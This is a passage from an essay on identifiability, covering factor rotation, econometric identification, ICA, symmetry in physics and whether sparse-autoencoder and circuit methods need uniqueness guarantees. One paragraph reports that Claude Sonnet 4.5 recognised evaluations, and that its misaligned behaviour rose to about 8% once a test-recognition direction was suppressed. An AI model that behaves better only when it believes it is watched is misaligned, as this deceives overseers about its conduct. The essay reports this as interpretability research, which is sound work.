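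Thurstone thought it was more than that. He plotted the loadings for each pair of factors and looked for "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the origin. If the points were spread evenly inside a circle, he found no choice of axes convincing. He also listed five conditions that he thought were probably enough to make a simple structure unique, but he had no proof.

In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, which replaced Thurstone's judgement by eye with a formula. Varimax calculates the variance of the squared loadings on each factor, adds these variances together, and finds the rotation that makes the sum largest. In the example, the squared loadings on each original factor are 0.64 three times and 0 three times, so the sum is 0.205. After the rotation, every squared loading is 0.32, so the sum is zero.

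When varimax follows principal component analysis, it amounts to a search for high kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng proved that, with unlimited data, its best rotation recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if they are independent and all have positive excess kurtosis. They also proved that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has positive excess kurtosis if its fourth moment is finite. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was checking one of the assumptions that make the rotation identifiable.

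He did not check the other assumption, independence. In the earlier example, "dog" and "labrador" are each absent from at least 98% of tokens, but they are strongly dependent. Varimax, like kurtosis, is also sensitive to outliers. When Rohe and Zeng analysed 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they had to discard 12 of the first 50 principal components because a few articles dominated them.

### Supply and demand

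The standard example in economics is a market for one good. Leaving out constants, suppose that

demand: q = −p + u
supply: q = p + v

where q is the quantity sold, p is the price, and u and v are shifts in demand and supply that nobody observes. An economist who records only prices and quantities sees where the two curves cross, and both curves keep moving. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Philip Wright with recognising the problem in 1915. Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand.

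Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows both equations, adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation, and presents the result, q = −p/3 + (2u + v)/3, as the demand curve. It slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, and every observation satisfies it, so no amount of data on price and quantity can show that it is not the true demand curve.

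Koopmans's remedy uses outside knowledge. Suppose rain increases supply but has no effect on demand, so that supply becomes q = p + r + v, where r is rainfall. A mixture of the two equations can no longer pass for the demand curve, because it would contain r. Solving the equations shows that an extra unit of rain lowers the price by half a unit and raises the quantity by half a unit, so the demand curve has a slope of −1. Philip Wright had already used weather this way in 1928, according to *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025). Data can show whether rain affects supply, but the claim that it doesn't affect demand has to come from knowledge of farms and shoppers.

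Koopmans noted that the trick would also fail if the model required u and v to be independent. But requiring independence does not determine the slopes if the shifts are Gaussian. When u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a demand slope of −2 and a supply slope of ½ also give uncorrelated shifts, as does any pair −a and 1/a. Uncorrelated Gaussian shifts are independent, so all these pairs meet this requirement. If at most one shift is Gaussian, only the true pair of lines meets it, by Comon's theorem.

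The choice of slopes matters when conditions change. Suppose the government taxes sellers one unit of money per unit of the good. With the true slopes, the price to buyers rises by 0.5. Slopes of −2 and ½ predict a rise of 0.2, and slopes of −½ and 2 predict 0.8, although all three pairs fit past data equally well. Koopmans accepted that predictions under unchanged conditions don't require identification.

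### Structures and models

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the general definition of identifiability. A *structure* is a particular distribution of the latent variables, together with particular equations connecting them to the observed variables. A *model* is the set of structures that the investigator considers possible. Two structures are equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed data. A structure is identifiable within a model if the model contains no other structure equivalent to it.

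By this definition, an investigator can always make a structure identifiable by ruling out its rivals. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote that scientific honesty requires basing a model on prior knowledge, and possibly on simplicity, "but not on the desire for identifiability". Their warning applies to constraints that researchers add to SAEs mainly to make different runs agree.

We can test an assumption if it limits what the observed data could look like, but not if it only selects among structures that would produce the same data. For example, economists might assume that rain affects supply but not demand. If they have no other such variable, they cannot use price and quantity data to test this assumption. If they assume the same about frost, they can calculate the demand slope from each variable, and the two answers should match. Koopmans and Reiersol held that data support a speculative model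 only to the extent that its testable assumptions hold up when tested against them.

They also compared how the two fields use zeros. Economists specify which variables are missing from which equations, whereas Thurstone assumed only that each factor had a certain number of zero loadings, without specifying where. With p factors, p − 1 zeros per factor can be enough for identification if their positions are known, but never if they are unknown. The positions of the zeros in a sparse code are also unknown, which is one reason its uniqueness theorems need such varied data.

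### A line measured with error

Also in 1950, Reiersol showed in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error* that non-Gaussian data can identify a relationship without any outside variable. Suppose a household's spending is β times its income, and surveys measure both with independent errors. The variances and covariance of the measurements give three equations in four unknowns: β, the variance of true income and the variances of the two errors.

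Third moments can supply the missing equation. Let x and y be measured income and spending, with their averages subtracted. If the errors are Gaussian and true income has third moment m, the average of x²y is βm and the average of xy² is β²m. Dividing the second by the first gives β. If true income is also Gaussian, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined.

Ben-Moshe (2014), in *Identification of Linear Regressions with Errors in all Variables*, restates Reiersol's full condition for independent errors. The slope is unidentifiable only if true income is Gaussian and at least one error contains an independent Gaussian part. As Lewbel notes, the usual assumption that everything is Gaussian is therefore the worst one for identification. But Ben-Moshe adds that most economists ignore higher moments because estimates based on them need large samples to be accurate and are sensitive to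 outliers.

### Shocks to an economy

A *vector autoregression* predicts several economic variables, such as inflation and interest rates, from their own past values. Its prediction errors η are mixtures of underlying shocks ε, such as a change in monetary policy or a jump in oil prices, so η = Hε. Economists use a *structural* vector autoregression (SVAR) to try to find H and the shocks. As with the two voices, correlations alone leave a rotation undetermined.

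Economists usually choose the rotation with economic restrictions. They might assume that inflation can't respond to interest rates within the same month, or find an outside variable related to the policy shock but no other. Weaker restrictions leave a range of rotations, and *Beyond Validity* (2026) treats the problem as working out which ones remain. In the market example, requiring demand to slope down and supply up would still allow every pair of slopes −a and 1/a with a > 0.

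In 2017, two groups (Gouriéroux, Monfort and Renne; Lanne, Meitz and Saikkonen) instead used ICA, which replaces the economic restrictions with the assumption that the shocks are independent and non-Gaussian.

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian (2022), in *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments*, object that independence is a much stronger assumption than zero correlation. In a crisis such as the Covid-19 recession, many shocks may become larger at once. Every rotation of the shocks could then look the same, as in the shared-volume example, and one popular ICA method would return an essentially arbitrary answer. A valid economic restriction would still identify the right rotation, because it requires only that the shocks be uncorrelated.

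Independence can at least be tested. In an online appendix, Montiel Olea and colleagues tested it by checking whether the squares of the estimated shocks were correlated. They rejected independence in some versions of a standard model of US monetary policy but not in others.

An assumption weaker than independence may sometimes be enough to identify the shocks. *Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions* (2025) replaces independence with a condition on a single higher-order moment. For instance, if two shocks share a volatility, their squares are correlated, but the average of ε₁²ε₂ is still zero. If the shocks are also skewed, third moments can identify them even though they are dependent.

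The second objection is that economic time series are short. Higher moments help only if the shocks differ from Gaussians by more than the estimation error. Forty years of quarterly figures give 160 observations, so the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about √(24/160), or 0.39, and a true value of 0.5 would be hard to tell from zero. Sample size is much less of a problem for language models, but more data does not remove dependence between features.

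Changes in volatility can also help identify H if they affect the shocks unequally. Comparing the covariance matrices of two periods then gives the columns of H, and comparing two other periods should give the same columns. Researchers could run this test on activations from different kinds of text, but it would not work in superposition, where H has more columns than rows.

Economists can also combine the two approaches. *Higher-order Moment Inequality Restrictions for SVARs* combines restrictions on the signs of the shocks' effects with loose conditions on the shape of the shocks' distributions. In the estimates that use both, a rise in geopolitical risk reduces investment, while sign restrictions alone give estimates too imprecise to be statistically significant.

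### Which shock is monetary policy?

Even when ICA separates the shocks correctly, economists still have to label them. In the market example, ICA would find one line with slope −1 and another with slope 1, and an economist would call the first demand because demand curves slope down. To label the shocks in an SVAR, economists look at how each one affects the other variables over the following months. Montiel Olea and colleagues say this takes only "a modicum of economic reasoning".

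That reasoning can still be circular. Suppose one shock raises interest rates and lowers inflation, and an economist therefore labels it a tightening of monetary policy. The fall in inflation was part of the reason for the label, so it is no longer evidence that tightening lowers inflation. A better label would be based on separate evidence, such as whether the shock is large on the dates of known policy decisions. ICA also returns as many shocks as there are variables, whether or not any of those shocks is a change in monetary policy.

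A causal order can sometimes match each shock to a variable. The *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model* (LiNGAM), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, assumes that each variable has its own independent shock and otherwise depends only on variables earlier in some order, which need not be known in advance. Forré proves that these assumptions remove the ambiguities that ICA leaves.

For example, suppose x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the shocks. ICA might return the components 2x₂ − x₁ and 3x₁, in either order. A variable must appear in the formula for its own shock. Since 3x₁ does not contain x₂, it must be the shock to x₁, so the other component is the shock to x₂. Rescaling each component so that its own variable has a coefficient of 1 gives e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁, which shows that x₁ affects x₂ with a coefficient of 0.5. With Gaussian shocks, a model in which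 x₂ affects x₁ would have fitted equally well.

The supply and demand example does not fit LiNGAM, because price and quantity determine each other. Each recovered component, q + p and q − p, contains both variables, so no causal order is possible. LiNGAM also cannot label features in the residual stream, because it attaches each shock to a measured coordinate, and the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary.

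### When identification supports a structural reading

Koopmans stressed that any inference about structure is conditional on the model, and this holds for every kind of latent variable. An identification theorem shows that only one answer is possible if the data arose in the assumed way, but showing that they did requires a separate argument.

In economics, the separate argument might concern the weather, the law or the timing of a central bank's decisions. Factor analysts have less evidence to draw on, since they can observe verbal ability only through its effects. But they can check whether a factor persists when the tests change. Koopmans and Reiersol point out that tests that appear in two sets should have the same loadings in both. Training SAEs on different collections of text is a similar check.

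Researchers who study neural networks can also run experiments, which economists can rarely do. They could change one property of a text and see how the activations change, much as Wright used changes in the weather. But the weather was useful to Wright because he had reason to believe that it did not affect demand directly. Network researchers would similarly need reason to believe that their edit changes only one feature, which is difficult to establish when the features are what they are trying to find.

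Lewbel recommends using assumptions about the form of a distribution alongside other sources of identification and comparing the estimates. If rainfall and non-Gaussian shocks gave the same demand slope, each estimate would support the other, because the two methods could fail for different reasons. The refusal direction in chat models has nearly this kind of support, since comparing labelled instructions and training an SAE without the labels both gave evidence for it. Most SAE atoms have no independent estimate to compare them with.

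## What the remaining freedom of order, sign and scale means

Suppose two researchers run ICA on the same activations. For a certain word, one reports a value of 4 for component 12, and the other reports −2 for component 305. If the two components lie along the same line, and the second researcher's values are always −½ times the first's, no theorem can show which researcher is right. The natural reply is that their results are the same. Physical theories often allow many descriptions of one situation, so philosophers of physics have worked out when such a reply is justified.

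### Surplus structure in physics

We can assign the terminals of a 9-volt battery potentials of 0 and 9 volts, or of 100 and 109. Both give the same electric field, which depends only on how the potential changes from place to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Faraday that illustrates this. Charging the outside of a hollow metal box raises the potential of everything inside by the same amount but doesn't affect the contents, whereas raising the temperature inside would burn them. James Clerk Maxwell concluded that the potential was "a mere scientific concept".

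Adding 100 volts to the electric potential everywhere is a gauge transformation, a change in the description that changes nothing physical. Michael Redhead, in a chapter of Brading and Castellani's *Symmetries in Physics* (2003), uses the term *surplus structure* for mathematics that goes beyond the physical structure it represents. For example, engineers calculate alternating currents with complex numbers, although the currents are real-valued.

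Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, sets out the usual argument for treating a quantity as surplus. If certain laws of motion are complete, and a quantity can vary under their symmetries, then the quantity is not real. For example, Newton's laws would still hold if every particle moved 5 mph faster towards the north, which suggests that there is no absolute velocity. Some philosophers justify this step by calling absolute velocity redundant. Dasgupta replies that if it existed, a particle's absolute velocity now would help to explain its absolute velocity later. He thinks the step is justified because absolute velocity is undetectable and we should do without undetectable structure.

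Read and Møller-Nielsen worry in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries* that accounts like this make symmetry itself redundant. This matters little for hidden sources, because identifiability already concerns what the data can distinguish.

Ismael and van Fraassen, in *Symmetry as a Guide to Superfluous Theoretical Structure*, argue that a transformation signals surplus structure only if it preserves both the laws and everything observable. We can apply their test to hidden sources by treating the model's assumptions, such as independence, as the laws:

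- Changing only the mixing matrix keeps the sources independent but changes the recordings.
- Rotating two independent Laplace sources by 45 degrees, and adjusting the matrix to compensate, preserves the recordings but makes the sources dependent.
- Flipping the sign of a source and its column of the matrix preserves both the recordings and the independence.

Only the sign flip passes. If the sources were Gaussian, the rotation would pass too, and the choice of axes would be surplus structure.

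### Order, sign and scale

Order is the simplest case. Ismael and van Fraassen imagine a theory with exactly two objects, one red and one black. They prefer to say that swapping the objects' names, *a* and *b*, relabels the same world rather than producing a second possible world, and they regard the choice of labelling as bookkeeping. The numbers assigned to a dictionary's atoms are labels of the same kind.

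For sign, only the choice of which end of a component to call positive is arbitrary. ICA therefore cannot determine whether a component is positive on a particular word, but it can determine whether the component has the same sign on two words. If the component's distribution is skewed, the data also show which end has the longer tail. Dewar's *Sophistication about Symmetries* (2019) considers a closely parallel case, a world containing only left-handed and right-handed gloves. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout would make no difference, but any two gloves would still either match or not.

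A sparse dictionary with non-negative codes does not have the freedom of sign, because flipping an atom would require a negative code. Each atom therefore defines a ray rather than a line. But requiring non-negative codes is a modeling choice that can affect the number of features, since the antipodal pairs found by SAEs disappear if codes can be negative.

The freedom of scale is a choice of unit. If a feature is three times as strong in one sentence as in another, that ratio stays the same when we double the length of the feature's atom and halve all the feature's strengths. Such ratios also require a fixed zero. Dasgupta notes that 100 is twice 50 in Celsius, but the same temperatures are 212 and 122 in Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zeros. Sparsity fixes the zero of a feature's strength, since adding a constant to a source that is usually zero would make it almost always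 active. In ICA, zero usually means the source's average over the data, so ratios can change with the choice of text.

Comparing the strengths of different features is harder. Suppose two atoms of length one have strengths 3 and 2 on some input, and the standard deviations of their strengths are 1.5 and 0.5. If we rescale both features to have variance one, the strengths become 2 and 4. The first feature adds the longer vector to the activation, but the second is stronger relative to its own usual variation. Both facts hold whatever units we use, and calling a feature "more active" could refer to either one.

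Scale can also affect which features a method finds. In an earlier example, the activation (3, 3) was the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strength 3, and also of (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 at strength √5. The total strengths are 6 and about 4.5, so an ℓ1 penalty favours the second pair. If we shorten the second pair to (2, 1)/5 and (1, 2)/5, their directions stay the same but their strengths rise to 5 each, so the penalty favours the first pair. The usual rule that atoms have length one is therefore an assumption that can change the result while a method is choosing the dictionary and codes, though it is harmless once they are fixed.

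### What an identified dictionary determines

Redhead describes two ways of dealing with surplus structure. One is to fix it by convention, as researchers do when they give every atom length one. The other, which Dewar calls *reduction*, is to use only quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged. In electrostatics, this means replacing the potential with the electric field.

For a dictionary, we could replace each atom dᵢ and its strength zᵢ with their product zᵢdᵢ, which is the feature's contribution to the activation. This product stays the same if the atom doubles and the strength halves, or if both change sign. We would then describe an activation as the sum of contributions from an unordered set of features.

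Dewar points out that reduction can make a theory explain less. For example, an electrostatic field has zero curl, meaning that it does not circulate. This follows if the field is the gradient of a potential, but without the potential, we have to add it as a separate law. Reducing the dictionary has a similar effect. If each contribution is a strength times a fixed atom, all of a feature's contributions must lie on one line. Without atoms, we have to state this as a separate condition.

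Dewar's alternative, *sophistication*, keeps the original description but treats versions related by a symmetry as equivalent. Researchers do something similar when they match the atoms of two SAEs before comparing them. If we accept this approach, the numbering of the atoms has no significance, and a counterpart to atom 12 in the second SAE is an atom that has the same direction and responds to the same inputs.

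*We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (Bradley and Weatherall, 2025) finds no important difference between reduction and one form of sophistication in physical field theories. It also argues that whether a symmetry signals redundancy depends on what we want the theory to express. Similarly, in a dictionary, the sign of an ICA component is redundant if we only want a list of directions, but someone who wants to strengthen a feature has to know which way to push. The effect of "add 5 units of component 12" depends on the sign and scale conventions. Adding five times what the component contributes on a particular word has the same effect under any convention.

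The theorems therefore identify an unordered set of lines, or of rays if codes must be non-negative. This is not a basis in the textbook sense, which is a set of linearly independent vectors that spans the space. If there are more atoms than dimensions, the atoms' directions also cannot be linearly independent.

### Why a rotation is different

A rotation changes which features there are. In the microphone example, when only one voice is active, the sum and difference signals are both active. The table shows which claims about the sources remain true under each change of description.

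| Claim | Reordering | Flipping signs | Changing units | Rotating by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one source is active now | Survives | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| This source is twice as strong as it was a minute ago | Survives | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| This source is positive now | Survives | Can fail | Survives | Can fail |
| This source has a higher value than that one | Survives | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
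| The sources' directions span this plane | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The harm an ambiguity does depends on what the alternatives disagree about, not on how many there are. A source can be rescaled in infinitely many ways without changing whether it is active. But if the data left just two possibilities, the voices or their sum and difference, we would not know whether one source was active or two.

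Two descriptions have the same sources, up to order, sign and scale, if each source in one is a multiple of a single source in the other. Suppose an invertible matrix M converts the source strengths in one description into those in the other and never changes how many sources are active. When only source i is active, the converted strengths have one non-zero entry, so column i of M has only one non-zero entry. Since M is invertible, these entries must fall in different rows. M can therefore only reorder the sources, flip their signs and rescale them.

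Rotating the whole residual stream does not raise this problem, because the atoms rotate with the activations.

### From invariant to real

The usual inference from symmetry is that a quantity is not real if it varies under the symmetries of complete laws. It doesn't follow that every invariant quantity is real. The symmetries of Newton's laws preserve simultaneity, so it is well defined in his theory. But that theory was wrong, and in special relativity simultaneity depends on the observer's motion.

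An identified dictionary can fail in the same way. The atoms for labradors and other dogs were well defined in the sparse model, but a later layer could still use "dog" as a single variable.

Judgements about what is surplus can also change. Redhead notes that the sum of kinetic and potential energy began as a purely mathematical device in mechanics, and that physicists came to regard it as real after thermodynamics was developed. In *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, Earman considers the inference from symmetry to redundancy well motivated for gauge symmetries, but denies that every symmetry implies redundancy.

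Singh rotated networks inside their attention heads, and the results show why it matters whether the laws are complete. If the only laws are those of the network's computation, the rotations are surplus. But after training with Adam, the products of the rotated copies' query and key matrices, which determine where the heads attend, differed by 56%, so the choice of rotation affected what the network learned.

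### Realist and instrumentalist readings

An instrumentalist can accept every identifiability theorem and still regard the identified directions as only the best compression of the data. If the average household has 2.4 members, everyone who calculates the average correctly gets the same answer, but no household has 2.4 people. A unique dictionary could likewise summarise a network's activations without corresponding to parts of its computation.

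The idea of compression fits sparse dictionaries well. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the ℓ1 penalty as a limited budget for which features compete. Leask and colleagues suggest that, if SAEs do not find canonical units, researchers could choose the dictionary size that suits their task. An instrumentalist can easily accept this, since the best compression depends on how many atoms the dictionary has, but a realist would have to explain why one size gives the true features.

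The instrumentalist can also point out that later layers receive only the activation x. This vector is the same whether we write it as a combination of the two voices or of their sum and difference, so the choice of description cannot affect what later layers compute.

I think the realist's best reply is that later layers' responses to changes in x can still single out one set of axes. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂). The effect of raising s₁ slightly does not depend on s₂. But if the sum signal is 1, raising it slightly has twice as much effect when the difference signal is 0 as when it is 3. The computation therefore splits into separate parts for the voices, but not for the rotated signals. Anyone can check this, whichever description they start with. If an SAE trained only on the activations found the same axes, compression alone would not explain the match.

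*Superposition as Lossy Compression* argues for realism more simply, from evidence that SAE features affect the network's behaviour, but this is weaker support because a rotated direction can affect behaviour too. In physics, Ghins (1998) argues in *Van Fraassen's Constructive Empiricism, Symmetry Requirements and Scientific Realism* that symmetry requirements make selective realism about theoretical objects more plausible than antirealism. A selective realist about networks could accept as real the directions along which the computation separates and treat the other atoms as a compression.

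An instrumentalist might reply that separability is only another fact about how the network's output depends on its input. For directions that have passed the test, the disagreement would then be largely about the word "real", since both sides would predict the same results from editing a feature. But a realist about the whole dictionary would expect most untested atoms to pass too, while an instrumentalist would have no particular reason to expect this. The evidence so far gives the realist little support, since Apollo Research's search for directions with few interactions failed on language models, possibly because of superposition.

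## Whether interpretability methods should carry identifiability guarantees

People use "identifiability guarantee" to mean three different things: agreement between independent runs (statistical identifiability), recovery of whatever generated the data (structural identifiability), and recovery of the variables that the network computes with. In the dog example, runs could agree on atoms for labradors and for other dogs without recovering d and r, the directions that the network added together. If an SAE did recover d and r, but every later layer used only their sum, neither atom would be a variable that the network computes with.

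### The case for guarantees

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a network, assumes that there is a true mechanism to find. They argue that if two SAEs lead to different mechanisms, those mechanisms can't both be correct.

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely measure and report consistency, partly for practical reasons. Labelling atoms takes a lot of work, and someone has to repeat it if the atoms change with every training run. When a company trains an SAE on private text and publishes only the dictionary and its labels, outsiders can't check the labels against the data. Agreement between runs is then one of the few signs that a feature isn't an accident of the starting weights.

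Researchers can also learn from a guarantee which assumption to check. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of training texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so an edit meant to change sentiment may also change the topic. This problem would not show up in scores on similar texts, but someone who knows the theorem can look for it before using the method.

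Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In about half, the wording could suggest more than the method had established, for example by calling something "the circuit" when it might be one of several. That count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

### Many explanations of one small network

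In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every *circuit*, a part of the network that connects inputs to output.

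They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or about 45,500 explanations in total for one very small network.

They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed by many algorithms, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For two candidate algorithms, they searched for neurons that could correspond to the intermediate steps. They tested each assignment of steps to neurons by replacing a step's value with its value from a different input, making the corresponding replacement in the network, and checking that the outputs still matched. They found 159 assignments that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

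As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

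Some of this variety is probably harmless. A working circuit with one idle connection added would count as a second circuit, and the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a second explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to tell explanations apart. But none of this explains how two different algorithms could both pass the replacement test.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. Several explanations can be acceptable for predicting and controlling a network, but the current standards are too weak for understanding how it works. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or pass several different kinds of test. They leave open whether uniqueness is achievable.

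Evidence from language models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a counting argument to prove that very different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Forty connections have about a trillion subsets, so some subsets with little in common will produce almost the same output, and the small difference won't change the model's answer if that answer leads by a clear margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models and found fewer alternative circuits when a model was confident, whereas the counting argument might lead us to expect more.

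It also matters whether the alternatives do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, while the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not. Choosing between circuits may matter little if they are interchangeable, but a report that names only one could mislead if they aren't.

### The case against making guarantees central

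A theorem gives little information about a real SAE that doesn't meet its assumptions, such as near-zero reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAEs recover the true generator, or that the features would remain identifiable on a different distribution of text.

A method can also give consistent results across runs without finding anything important. Principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run if no two variances are equal, so a researcher who judged methods by stability alone would rate it very highly. But that stability is no reason to think that a network computes with those directions.

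The claim that two mechanisms cannot both be correct also needs qualification. One account of a network might describe how it handles animals and another how it handles breeds of dog, and both could be true. Two SAEs could also learn different parts of one large dictionary. Their results would conflict only if each were presented as complete, or if they gave incompatible answers to the same question.

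*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But it argues that once researchers have chosen the questions, the permitted form of explanation and the measure of error, the network determines which explanations are best. If several are equally good, researchers should report them all. On this view, it makes sense to call a network identifiable only with respect to a particular question.

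The most practical objection is that researchers can test directly whether a method is useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity, but learned more from trying to use them. For example, the team expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

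The team's example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could learn that the original result was misleading without proving that the direction was unique.

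Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on one task justifies trust on other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the first task and fail the next. This is a good reason to want more than one benchmark, but a weaker reason to want a theorem. A guarantee for the training data doesn't automatically extend to new data either, and a test on the new data might settle the question with less effort.

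Different uses need different guarantees. A linear classifier that uses every coordinate doesn't need particular axes. Steering a model may need only the right subspace for a group of related concepts. The case for a guarantee is strongest for editing one piece of knowledge without affecting others, which needs the individual axes.

### Better encoders and dictionaries

The changes that Nelson and colleagues made to SAEs did not make them consistently more useful. The table lists the SAEs' scores on Pythia-160M, ordered from the SAE whose codes agreed most between runs to the one whose codes agreed least. The first column is the language model's loss when run on the rebuilt activations, so lower is better. The third measures how well removing atoms stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and the fourth measures whether removing a concept's atoms leaves classifiers for other concepts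 intact.

| SAE | Language model's loss | Sparse probing | Removing a misleading cue | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-signed TopK | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| With isometry penalty | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| Standard TopK | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The most stable SAE scored worst on three of the four measures, and the least stable scored best on two. The differences in sparse probing are too small to matter. The test with a misleading cue may favour standard TopK, because the test sets atoms to zero, which clearly means "absent" only when codes can't be negative. These results still don't support the idea that a more stable SAE is generally more useful.

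The five-step encoder added 10–15% to training time, while the isometry penalty added almost none. The penalty reduced agreement between the SAEs' own codes on Pythia, but when matching pursuit computed the codes from the same dictionaries, agreement rose from 0.398 to 0.472. The penalty therefore seems to have improved the dictionary in a way the one-step encoder could not use.

### Side information

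Another option is to give the method more information about the data. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several concepts but not all. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture, but not in shape or object. The autoencoder receives only the difference between the two activations, without labels, and is trained to reconstruct it using as few concept changes as possible.

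They prove that the method recovers the changing concepts, up to order and scale, if concepts act linearly and the pairs are varied enough. For any two concepts, some pairs must change one without the other, and the size of the changes must vary freely. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out, so the method can't find them. The number of concepts that do change can't exceed the number of dimensions, which excludes superposition among them. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the average number of concepts that change in a pair.

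Pairs can help with nested concepts, which an ordinary sparse dictionary fails to recover. Replacing a labrador with another dog changes the activation by −r, replacing another dog with a table changes it by −d, and replacing a labrador with a table changes it by −d − r. With two atoms, the sparsest explanation uses the two most common of these three directions. If most pairs are of the first two kinds, the atoms will be d and r, as desired. If labradors are mostly replaced with tables, one atom will point along d + r. (The theorem does not cover this example, because the changes always have the same size.) The analyst's choice of pairs can therefore determine which concepts the method finds.

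Other side information has similar drawbacks. The feature anchoring method of Tang and colleagues pulls some atoms towards directions the analyst already knows. With 30 anchors, a TopK SAE for the image model CLIP recovered 24% of the target directions, up from none. But the anchors and the targets were both average activations for labelled classes of images, so the result depends on those averages being the right features. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) instead derives a guarantee from how concepts influence one another over the course of a text, which requires assumptions about those influences.

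### Near-orthogonal features

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, adapted the network to the dictionary. They trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, penalizing overlaps between the SAE's 65,536 atoms, and placed it in the middle of the model so that all information had to pass through 20 active atoms. They then froze the atoms and retrained the model around them on mathematics problems.

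As the penalty increased, the model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not fall significantly, and edits became more isolated. In one example, after the feature for "Mike" was replaced with one for the prefix "aqua", the model still solved the problem correctly but wrote about Aquaman.

The theorem bounds the side effects of an edit using the sum of an atom's squared overlaps with all the others. With so many atoms in 2,304 dimensions, that sum averages at least 27 however well training spreads the atoms out, so the bound is weak. The edits probably work better than the bound suggests because only 20 atoms are active at once.

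Near-orthogonality does not single out one set of axes, because rotating the whole dictionary leaves every overlap between atoms unchanged. Only the retraining ties these atoms to the network, so any explanation based on them describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

### Interventions

Interventions can supply information that no amount of passive observation would. In *causal representation learning*, the search for hidden causal variables, many theorems require data in which something has changed those variables. For a language model, this could mean rewriting a text to change only its sentiment. Such edits help identify concepts in the text, but finding out what the network uses in its computation requires changing its activations.

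*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if some explanation answers every question exactly, further questions can only reduce the number of explanations that do. So it helps to replace a value with one from another input as well as deleting it. Even that may not single out one explanation, since all 159 placements in the XOR network passed a test of this kind. Backup pathways make this harder, because researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

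The designs also differ in which of the three guarantees they address:

| Design | Agreement between runs | Generator of the data | Variables the network computes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step encoder, isometry penalty | Yes, if error is near zero and codes are varied | Only if a sparse code generated the data | No |
| Paired texts | Yes, for concepts that change | Yes, if concepts are linear and pairs are varied | No |
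| Known anchor directions | Encouraged for the anchored atoms | Only if the anchors are correct | Only if the anchors are correct |
| Near-orthogonal atoms with retraining | No | No | Partly, by changing the network |
| Interventions on activations | Can rule out some alternatives | No | Yes, but several explanations may remain |
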